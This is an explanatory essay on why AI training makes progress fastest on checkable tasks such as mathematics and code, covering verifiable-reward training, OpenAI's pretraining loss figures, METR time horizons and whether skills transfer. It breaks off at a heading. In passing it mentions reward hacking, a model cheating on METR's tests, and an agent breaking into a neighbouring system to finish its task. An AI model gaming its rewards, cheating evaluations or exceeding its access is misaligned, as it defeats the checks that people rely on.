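# How AI risks shift when progress is fastest in mathematics, coding and other checkable tasks

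## How AI models are trained and why checkable tasks improve fastest

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text and computer code in response to written requests, and with additional software they can also search the web, run programs and work through long assignments with little supervision. Their skills have grown unevenly. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, which is a gold-medal score. Leading models that year still miscounted objects in pictures and struggled to recover from basic errors in long projects, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys evidence published before December 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review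 from July 2026, describes a similar pattern at a higher level of ability, with AI ahead of human experts on well-specified tasks with clear tests but measurably behind people in long-run reliability and genuine novelty.

Much of the reason lies in how developers train these models.

### Pretraining

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and code. Given the words "the court dismissed the", it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more probable. This goes on for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The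 model picks up grammar, facts, programming conventions and some reasoning because they all help to predict text. Developers usually score the model by its log-perplexity, which is its average prediction error per token on text or code held out of training, so a lower score is better.

Pretraining gives a model practice at every kind of writing in its training text, such as recipes, court rulings and Python programs. The model learns by imitating that text, so a clumsy proof counts as much as an elegant one. According to OpenAI's November 2026 figures, gains from pretraining came slowly from 2022 to 2025 and much faster in 2026. Even in the slow years, models got sharply better at mathematics and code. For 2025, Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of the improvement to what developers do after pretraining.

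### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For chat assistants, the score traditionally came from people, who compared answers and picked the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term and described a rule that gave an answer 10 points if it passed the check and zero otherwise.

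In each round of training, the model makes many attempts at a task. A checker, usually a small program, tests each attempt and rewards those that pass. The training program then updates the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the next round starts with new tasks and a slightly better model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic of the update for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

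Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of dates and returns the longest gap between neighbouring ones. The checker is a set of unit tests, short programs that feed the function an input and compare the result with a known answer. One test uses dates out of order, another an empty list. The model writes eight versions. Six forget to sort the dates or crash on the empty list, and two pass everything. Give each pass a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The method then computes an "advantage" for every attempt:

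advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing version gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing versions and lowers it for those in the other six, with each pass weighing three times as much as each failure. To keep the process stable, training caps how strongly any one attempt can drive an update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

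The update reinforces whole attempts because the check doesn't identify which line made the difference. If both passing versions sort the dates first and also name a variable "tmp", the update reinforces both habits equally. Over thousands of tasks, though, sorting and guarding against empty inputs keep appearing in passing attempts while the variable name does not, so the useful habits accumulate.

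Under the same formula, if only one attempt in eight passes, it gets about +2.65, a stronger push than before. If none pass, every reward equals the average and the attempts provide no signal for the update. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before practice can improve it, which is one reason RLVR depends on good pretraining.

Early gains were small and mostly limited to the skill being trained. The smallest *Tulu 3* model's score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over twelve benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Whether gains in one skill spread to others, which is called transfer, is a separate question. A few months later, much larger gains appeared. Guo and colleagues trained a pretrained model purely on rule-based rewards, mostly for correct answers, to produce R1-Zero. Its score on a hard American mathematics contest rose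 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody told the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work and try alternatives.

The training run took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. A person who spent five minutes marking each attempt would need more than 200 working years.

### A task without a checker

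The owner of a small firm might ask a model how to answer her largest customer, who wants a 10% price cut. The model can again write eight replies, which might advise her to refuse, concede half, or offer the cut in return for a longer contract, but no program can tell which of them are good advice. The owner can follow only one, so she can't find out how the other seven would have turned out. The result may take months to arrive, and it will depend on the customer's budget and mood as much as on the advice.

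When answers can't be checked automatically, developers can collect ratings of them and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The score then measures whether advice looks good to a rater, and a model trained on it will learn to produce advice that looks good for reasons that have little to do with being right. Because of this problem, which engineers call reward hacking, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the finished version of their model. Those 400 updates are a small fraction of the training that R1-Zero got on checkable problems.

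Even so, the final stage raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. So scores also rise on tasks without a checker. But a preference score is close to what the training rewarded, so it is weak evidence that the model's advice got better.

### What makes a task checkable

A checkable task is one where somebody, usually with the help of a program, can tell right from wrong quickly, cheaply and reliably. A judgement task, such as choosing a research direction, has no clear and fast test of success. Most work falls somewhere between the two, depending on how well it can be checked. Faster checks allow more rounds in a training run, and cheaper checks let a developer grade more attempts. If the check is unreliable, the model learns the quirks of the test instead of the task. Training on millions of attempts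 is also practical only if thousands of checks can run at the same time.

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar list in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He added that people must agree on what a good solution is, and that it helps if the check can rank solutions by quality. Under his "verifier's law", how easily developers can train an AI on a task is "proportional" to how easily they can check the results.

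Code and mathematics do well on every criterion. Simple unit tests finish in seconds, cost almost nothing and run in parallel on as many machines as the developer can rent. A contest problem with an answer key needs a single comparison, and programs such as Lean can check each step of a full proof. Reliability is the main weakness for code, since a program can pass a thin set of tests and still be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as the only way RLVR's rewards can mislead. By contrast, one of Wei's examples, a new diet of only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

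Progress is uneven even within programming. Guo and colleagues report that they did little reinforcement learning on large software-engineering tasks because evaluating them took so long, and that DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at these tasks than the company's previous model. The tasks could be checked, but only slowly, and the gains were smaller. This explanation comes from the developers and was not tested in a controlled comparison, but it fits the theory well.

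It is also out of date as a description of what models can do. By spring 2026, the best coding systems could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base, according to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Developers seem able to work around slow checks. As Wei points out, they can also make tasks more checkable by writing answer keys and thorough tests before training starts.

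### Karpathy's argument and the word "jagged"

Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in November 2025. He wrote that traditional software easily automates what you can specify, while neural networks easily automate what you can verify. How easily a neural network can automate a task depends on how far it can "practice" the task. In the passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy says that practice needs an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score them. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* accepts the contrast but warns that building the checks might be harder than training the models.

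The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check, that AI has solved most of them, and that hard-to-check benchmarks have trouble becoming popular. That leaves few benchmarks for measuring whether AI has stalled or advanced on hard-to-check tasks. Some of the apparent gap between mathematics and business strategy, for example, may therefore reflect a lack of measurement. The law also says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, which nobody has shown precisely because verifiability has no agreed unit.

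The uneven profile is usually called "jagged", a term older than RLVR. It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff. On 18 tasks within the reach of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond its reach, 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short lesson in using it. Tasks within and beyond the model's reach can look equally hard to the person doing them. In 2024 Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves, and The Indian Express credits him with the phrase "jagged intelligence".

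GPT-4 was already jagged when it came out, before RLVR had a name, so RLVR cannot be the source of all jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind suggest in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that RLVR may add to it. They propose an index that scores a model on each task by its distance from the human average, in standard deviations, and then measures how widely those scores spread. In their worked example, the index fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was less jagged because it had caught up on visual puzzles. But the example covers only two tasks, contest mathematics and the puzzles, and both have answer keys, so it doesn't show whether progress on judgement tasks is keeping pace.

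### Measuring skills and dangers

A model's time horizon, which can be used to compare growth across skills, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

Doubling time is the time a measured quantity takes to double. Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon on software tasks, but newer measurements have superseded that figure. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR, the research organisation behind the measure, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Differences in doubling time compound, so over two years a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every twelve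 months grows fourfold.

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine and a textbook. It can be negative, as the consultants found. Severity is how much harm a threat would do if it came true. Tractability is how much a given effort reduces a risk. A flaw that one software update would fix is highly tractable, even if it allows a severe attack.

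Who or what causes the harm also matters. In misuse, a person deliberately does damage with a model's help, as when a criminal obtains working attack code. Harm can also come from a model that acts outside its instructions. An AI agent told to repair a slow database might break into a neighbouring system because that is the quickest way to finish. Bengio and colleagues class misuse as "malicious use" and put loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, among "malfunctions". Both examples draw on the same skill, but vetting customers, which may stop the criminal, does nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

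Breaking into a computer is also fairly easy to check, since the attempt either gains access or fails. Persuading a voter or planning a campaign that takes years is much harder to score. If AI improves faster at some skills than others, the dangers that depend on those skills may also grow faster.

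## Checking whether pretraining has stalled

A common explanation for uneven progress is that pretraining has stalled. Pretraining gives a model its broad knowledge, so that knowledge would have stopped growing while RLVR kept improving skill at checkable tasks. Dangers that depend on broad knowledge would then grow slowly.

Finished products don't reliably show whether pretraining has stalled, because a new chatbot may answer better than last year's due to better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, a search tool or more computing time per answer. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a developer has to compare the base model (the model as it stands when pretraining ends) with earlier base models on the same text. Until late 2026, outsiders had almost no results from such comparisons for the leading companies' models.

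### OpenAI's measurements

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Every model predicted each next token in the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training. Pachocki also names the abilities that appeared at several levels of log-perplexity.

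| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Later models of 2026 | above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
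| 0.68 to 0.70 | The next range OpenAI expects to enter | 50–51% | Unknown |

The percentages in the table follow from the definition of log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher and author, sets out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

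log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. To turn the average back into a probability, raise e (about 2.718) to the power of minus the log-perplexity. At 0.91 this gives 0.40, and at 0.76 it gives 0.47. So the drop from GPT-4 to the mathematics model means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%. ("Typical" here is the geometric mean.)

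This seemingly modest gain multiplies over a passage. Over 100 tokens, roughly a short function, a difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. On average, then, the newer model assigns the exact code a programmer wrote about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 did.

An average can also hide where the improvement happened. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and variable names that have already appeared. Suppose four tokens in five are so easy that both models get them almost perfectly right. All the error then comes from the remaining fifth, where it drops from 4.55 to 3.80 per token, and the typical probability of the right token doubles from 1.1% to 2.2%. These hard tokens are where a programmer decides what the code should do next, so doubling that probability could matter a good deal.

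No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what a programmer types is unpredictable even in principle. Pachocki says nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the error that any model could remove. If it were 0.3, the same drop would have removed about a quarter. Near the floor, he expects small further reductions in log-perplexity to go with larger jumps in ability.

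This arithmetic can't predict which abilities will come with a given score. Pachocki concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, so the right-hand column of the table is a record of what happened at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, also questions whether the falling score caused the rise in mathematical ability. He points out that everything about these models improves over time, so the two would go together even if one did little to cause the other.

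### Slow until 2025, fast in 2026

Researchers at METR replotted the data by date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

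The figure of 7.1 is uncertain. METR fitted a bent line with four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) to at most 13 models. It left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The chart also places models by the date of release or evaluation, so a company that held back a finished model for months would seem to have improved later than it did. A few more models could easily change 7.1 to five or ten, but the error would have to be much larger for the two slopes to be equal.

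The slow period was also flatter than its slope suggests, because almost the entire decline came at the start. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while a rate of 0.022 a year adds up to only about 0.07 over the roughly three years before the break. Mowshowitz reads the chart the same way and sees little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from almost three years later.

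GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, is an important exception. It scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which was released in 2026. So OpenAI could already pretrain a better model in the middle of the flat stretch, yet the next several models were no better than GPT-4 on this test. This may be because larger models cost more to run. The chart would show the same flat line whether a company had run out of ideas or found its best base model too expensive to sell.

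Meanwhile, the finished products got much better. Developers introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called a chain of thought, greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its log-perplexity, which Pachocki lists as one of his measure's weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year.

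*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, another Epoch AI analysis, makes it more likely that the later training was responsible. It found the acceleration in three of four measures. On the fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, progress followed a single straight line. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and one explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. But several things changed within the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer each question, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

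The claim that pretraining stalled is roughly right for the models OpenAI released from GPT-4 to the end of 2025, at least as predictors of code, but it is wrong for 2026. The improvement starts with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, with a further gap to the internal model. Models from 2024 and 2025 improved mostly through what happened after pretraining, so findings from studies that tested them may not carry over to models whose pretraining has also improved.

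### Why the line bent

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power finally paying off, and less to AI doing some of the research. Outsiders cannot check how much each contributed, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which would show whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more computing power.

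gw (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, offers a more deflationary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply the delayed research all at once and put its accumulated computing power into a series of larger training runs. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave time for this. gw regards this as the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

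It is a good candidate, though it relies on public remarks and guesses about which model is which. GPT-4.5 fits it awkwardly because that model was a successful scale-up during the supposed stall.

If 2026 was a year of catching up, log-perplexity will fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, and a long average is a better guide to future progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the mathematics model in autumn 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. That is twice the slow rate and little more than a quarter of the fast one. At 0.043 a year, OpenAI would need about 17 to 22 months to get from 0.76 to the range of 0.70 to 0.68, where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities. At the 2026 rate, it would need five or six months.

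### What the test text can and cannot show

The biggest weakness of the evidence is that all of the test text is code. A model does well on it if it knows common programming libraries, follows the logic of a function and picks up the habits of OpenAI's engineers. It rarely needs to know about unrelated subjects, such as how a tropical disease spreads. A developer can also improve the score by training on more code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things developers adjust. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, some of the improvement could have come without the model learning more about other subjects, and its knowledge of them could even have got worse.

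Pachocki chose this sample because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress. He says in a footnote that it would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those older models trained on, which concedes that a code score can misrepresent general ability. He proposes using general text instead for comparisons that include those models. A curve for general text from GPT-4 onwards would be much better evidence on the question about knowledge.

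The sample is also small, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to Mowshowitz. This matters less for comparisons between models, because every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually hard passage raises all their scores. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code is a poor guide to other code.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the shape of the curve. OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's errors on it add up to 910, for an average of 0.91 per token. The new tokenizer might cut the same file into 950 slightly longer tokens. A model that predicts the file exactly as well would still have errors of 910, but its average would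 be 0.96, so it would appear to have lost about two years of progress at the slow rate.

If something like this happened, pretraining improved more in 2024 and 2025 than the chart shows, and the 2026 rate was perhaps four times the earlier rate, not seven. But the tokenizer switch came too early to produce the fall in 2026. A measurement change could explain that fall too only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again or changed something else about the measurement.

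The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports the objection, doubts it but grants that it is possible. It is quite plausible that part of the shape is an artefact, since the tokenizer could account for some of the flatness before 2026. If the whole shape were an artefact, something else would have to explain why models that score better on this test also began solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years. Better reinforcement learning could in principle have done that without any gains from pretraining, so the mathematical results support the curve but don't prove it.

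Figures from other companies would help, but there are few. Developers usually treat such data as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found none from OpenAI's competitors when the essay appeared. Soon afterward, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's figure is well below GPT-4's, but one result isn't enough to tell when the company's progress sped up or whether it ever stalled.

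Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the Microsoft result, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead. This divides a model's total error by the size of the file, which is the same whichever tokenizer is used. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish figures even if nobody can compare them across companies yet, because the trend within one company's models is still informative. He thinks securities rules may prevent Anthropic, which recently sold shares to the public, from doing so before 14 December 2026. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI speeds up research there, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

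### Testing knowledge directly

A closed-book recall test comes closer to measuring what people mean by knowledge. The model answers short factual questions without search or other tools, so it can rely only on what its weights retain. OpenAI's essay includes no such results, so its figures don't show whether knowledge of the wider world grew along with skill at predicting code.

To detect a plateau, the test has to use the same questions for successive generations of models. The facts it covers should predate the earliest model's training cutoff, or newer models will score higher just because their training data is more recent. They should also be obscure enough to distinguish models that retained more from those that retained less, such as the name of the engineer who designed a provincial railway bridge. Every recent model can name the capital of France, so that question wouldn't help.

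Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. This reduces its wrong answers and may also reduce its right ones, even though the model has lost no knowledge. The test should therefore count wrong answers and refusals to guess separately, and use base models where possible.

If recall of obscure facts was flat from 2023 to 2025 and then rose in 2026, knowledge followed the same path as code, and the case for a continuing stall would be very weak. If recall stayed flat in 2026 while log-perplexity on code fell, knowledge would have stalled, and a test made of programs would not detect it. This second result would matter most for threats that depend on knowing many facts outside software.

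### How people misjudge a plateau

A disappointing release is unreliable evidence that pretraining has stalled. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra follows the fastest improvement in pretraining since the series began. Yet Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged the model intelligent but less useful than before in many ways, and kept using a competitor's product for most of his work. A customer with the same experience might well have concluded that pretraining had stalled, but the problems could have come from later training or from the way OpenAI set up the product.

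It is just as easy to wrongly infer progress in pretraining from a strong release. OpenAI's releases in 2024 and 2025 impressed many users while the underlying base models hardly changed.

Old tests also mislead, because they leave newer models little room to improve their scores. According to OpenAI, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by about the time of GPT-4. If a model already answers 98% of a test's questions correctly, its successor can score at most two points higher, even if it has learned twice as much.

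## Testing whether gains in checkable tasks spread to other skills

Even if pretraining had stalled, risk would shift toward checkable skills only if RLVR mainly improved performance on the tasks developers train on and similar ones. If training on mathematics also makes a model a better negotiator, uneven training matters much less.

In spring 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement in the graded areas would spill over into other tasks. Fast progress across the board needs a favourable answer to only one of these questions. For example, a company could improve its models' legal analysis by training on it directly, if it can grade that work as easily as code, or by relying on skill that carries over from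 coding.

Toner also distinguishes tasks that are easy to check from tasks that have a definite answer. Whether a reaction will produce a particular chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. Many different poems could meet a list of odd constraints, but a reader can quickly check whether a given poem does. Automatic grading could therefore become possible for some creative work before it does for much of science.

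She guessed that automatic grading would extend to a few more fields and cover a small part of what people want from AI. She also guessed that spillover would be strong enough for developers to fill many of the gaps with hand-made training sets of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples. She didn't know how broad each set could be. One set might cover everything involved in managing an online business, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. If they needed separate sets, AI would improve mostly at skills for which some company had a reason to build one.

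### METR's update of November 2026

Until recently, METR's time horizon was little help in testing whether gains spread to other skills, because METR measured it on software tasks. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do most of what a person does in 16 hours. His example was watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly.

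METR was also running out of hard tasks. To find a model's horizon, it plots the success rate against task length, fits a curve and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of 32-hour tasks. On a scale of doublings, the curve crosses 50% about a third of the way between them, at roughly 13 hours. Without the 32-hour tasks, METR would have to guess where the curve goes beyond eight hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At one doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR (2026) also found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating.

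On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks to its old suite that it estimates would take people far longer than the existing ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

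Estimating task lengths adds another source of error. If every estimate were twice the true length, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. If longer tasks were overestimated by a larger factor, progress would look faster than it was.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The newer figure, about 110 days, falls between these estimates, so the trend seems to have continued at much the same pace.

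The choice of tasks can change such estimates substantially. Using its first suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023 (uncertainty range 129 to 211 days). Switching to the second suite lowered the estimate to 131 days, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

The new judgement tasks give more direct evidence about whether gains spread. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of these evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, by contrast, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

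These statements are hard to reconcile. Both articles relay other journalists' accounts, so some of METR's wording may have changed. The statements could all be roughly true if METR's bar is a minimum standard and a useful evaluation must be considerably better. The best models would then be around that minimum without having produced anything METR's staff wanted to use.

Either way, the result measures how good the models are now. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they are improving, which matters more for forecasting risk. The models moved from clearly below the bar to its edge in one year, but nobody can convert that into a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Pretraining also accelerated during that year, so the better evaluation designs may not have come from practice at coding.

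OpenAI has found a similar gap, with its models doing worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. Differences in checkability don't fully explain why success rates vary among the employees' tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models, although such code is probably at least as easy to test.

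### Isolating the effect of practice

A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same model, one given RLVR on mathematics alone and the other given no further training. Both would then take tests in mathematics and in skills that neither had practised. Researchers would measure how far the trained copy outscored the other, and divide its gain in the unpractised skills by its gain in mathematics. A ratio near one would mean that practice builds general ability, while a ratio near zero would mean that the gains stay within mathematics.

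The *Tulu 3* results allow a rough version of this calculation. The smallest model gained 3.3 points in grade-school mathematics, which accounts for almost 0.3 of the 0.4-point rise in its average over twelve benchmarks, because the mathematics test is one of the twelve. The other eleven rose by an average of about 0.14 points, so the ratio of their gain to the mathematics gain is around 0.04. This ratio overstates how far the mathematics gain spread, because the training also included instruction-following tasks that a program could check, and one of the eleven tests covers that skill. But the calculation describes a small training run in 2024. With a mathematics gain of only 3.3 points, there was little improvement that could spread to other skills, and the large runs that followed could behave differently.

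There is reason to expect gains in checkable tasks to spread to other skills. During DeepSeek's much larger run, R1-Zero began to check its own work and try alternatives. Toner thinks that such habits, and breaking problems into smaller pieces, should be useful almost anywhere. She also cites a 2022 evaluation by Liang and colleagues in which models trained on code beat models trained on text at reasoning problems, including some posed in ordinary language. That result predates RLVR, but it suggests that training on code can improve reasoning outside programming.

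How much these habits help probably depends on whether the model can recognise its own mistakes. Backtracking works well in a proof because a wrong turn eventually produces a contradiction. It should also help a model check a contract, where two clauses may conflict. It would probably help less in a negotiation, because a model could review a poor opening offer at length without finding anything wrong. If this is right, skill will spread first to tasks where errors become visible during the work.

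Commercial products are poor evidence of whether gains spread, because companies rarely publish enough about how they trained them. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, got strong reviews in 2025 for work that is neither mathematics nor code. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade browsing automatically at scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had helped the model learn a new job with little further training. The first would mean that developers can check more kinds of task, and only the second would be transfer.

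Some of the advantage on checkable tasks can't transfer at all, because it comes from the checker at the moment of use. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, after making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and choosing one by a method that OpenAI didn't disclose. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a reliable checker picks out any correct solution. With 1,024 independent attempts, its chance of success is

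1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

With 1,024 attempts and a checker to pick out correct answers, the model goes from almost certain failure to success nearly two times in three without learning anything. On a task with no checker, someone would have to read through the 1,024 answers to find a correct one.

### Rubrics and AI graders

Developers don't have to wait for gains to spread to other skills if they can grade more kinds of work. One method is to have a second model judge the work. Toner points out that the judge doesn't need to do the task well itself, just as someone who can't design a logo can often tell a professional one from an amateur one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between doing a task and judging the result the generation-verification gap.

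A written rubric narrows the judge's task. For the letter about the 10% price cut, an experienced sales manager might award four points for promising nothing the firm can't deliver, three for working out what the discount would cost, two for proposing an alternative and one for a friendly tone. The judge checks each item and adds up the points. A letter that meets every item except the first scores 6 out of 10, or 0.6, and the training program can use that score instead of a pass or fail.

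Partial credit helps on hard tasks, where every attempt might fail a pass-or-fail test. If one letter scores 0.6 and another scores 0.3, training can still reinforce the better one.

Reward hacking remains a problem, though. A model might learn to include a calculation and an alternative in every letter, even when a short, firm refusal would work better.

Errors by the judge also do more damage as tasks get harder, because good answers are rarer. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If half of 100,000 answers are good, it rewards 50,000 good answers and 500 bad ones. If only one in 1,000 is good, it rewards 100 good answers and 999 bad ones, so about 91% of the rewards go to bad answers. A judge that works well for assessing routine letters could therefore be useless for assessing choices of research direction.

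METR's test with philosophical arguments is relevant here because an AI judge would have to do the same kind of scoring. If models score arguments less well than people do, developers who use those models as judges will pass the errors on to the models they train. A cheap judge that is somewhat worse than a person may still be good enough for training, at least until the model being trained learns to exploit its mistakes. Toner calls it an empirical question whether training with AI judges works for any given type of problem, and she expected the large developers to try it widely.

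### One ability or many

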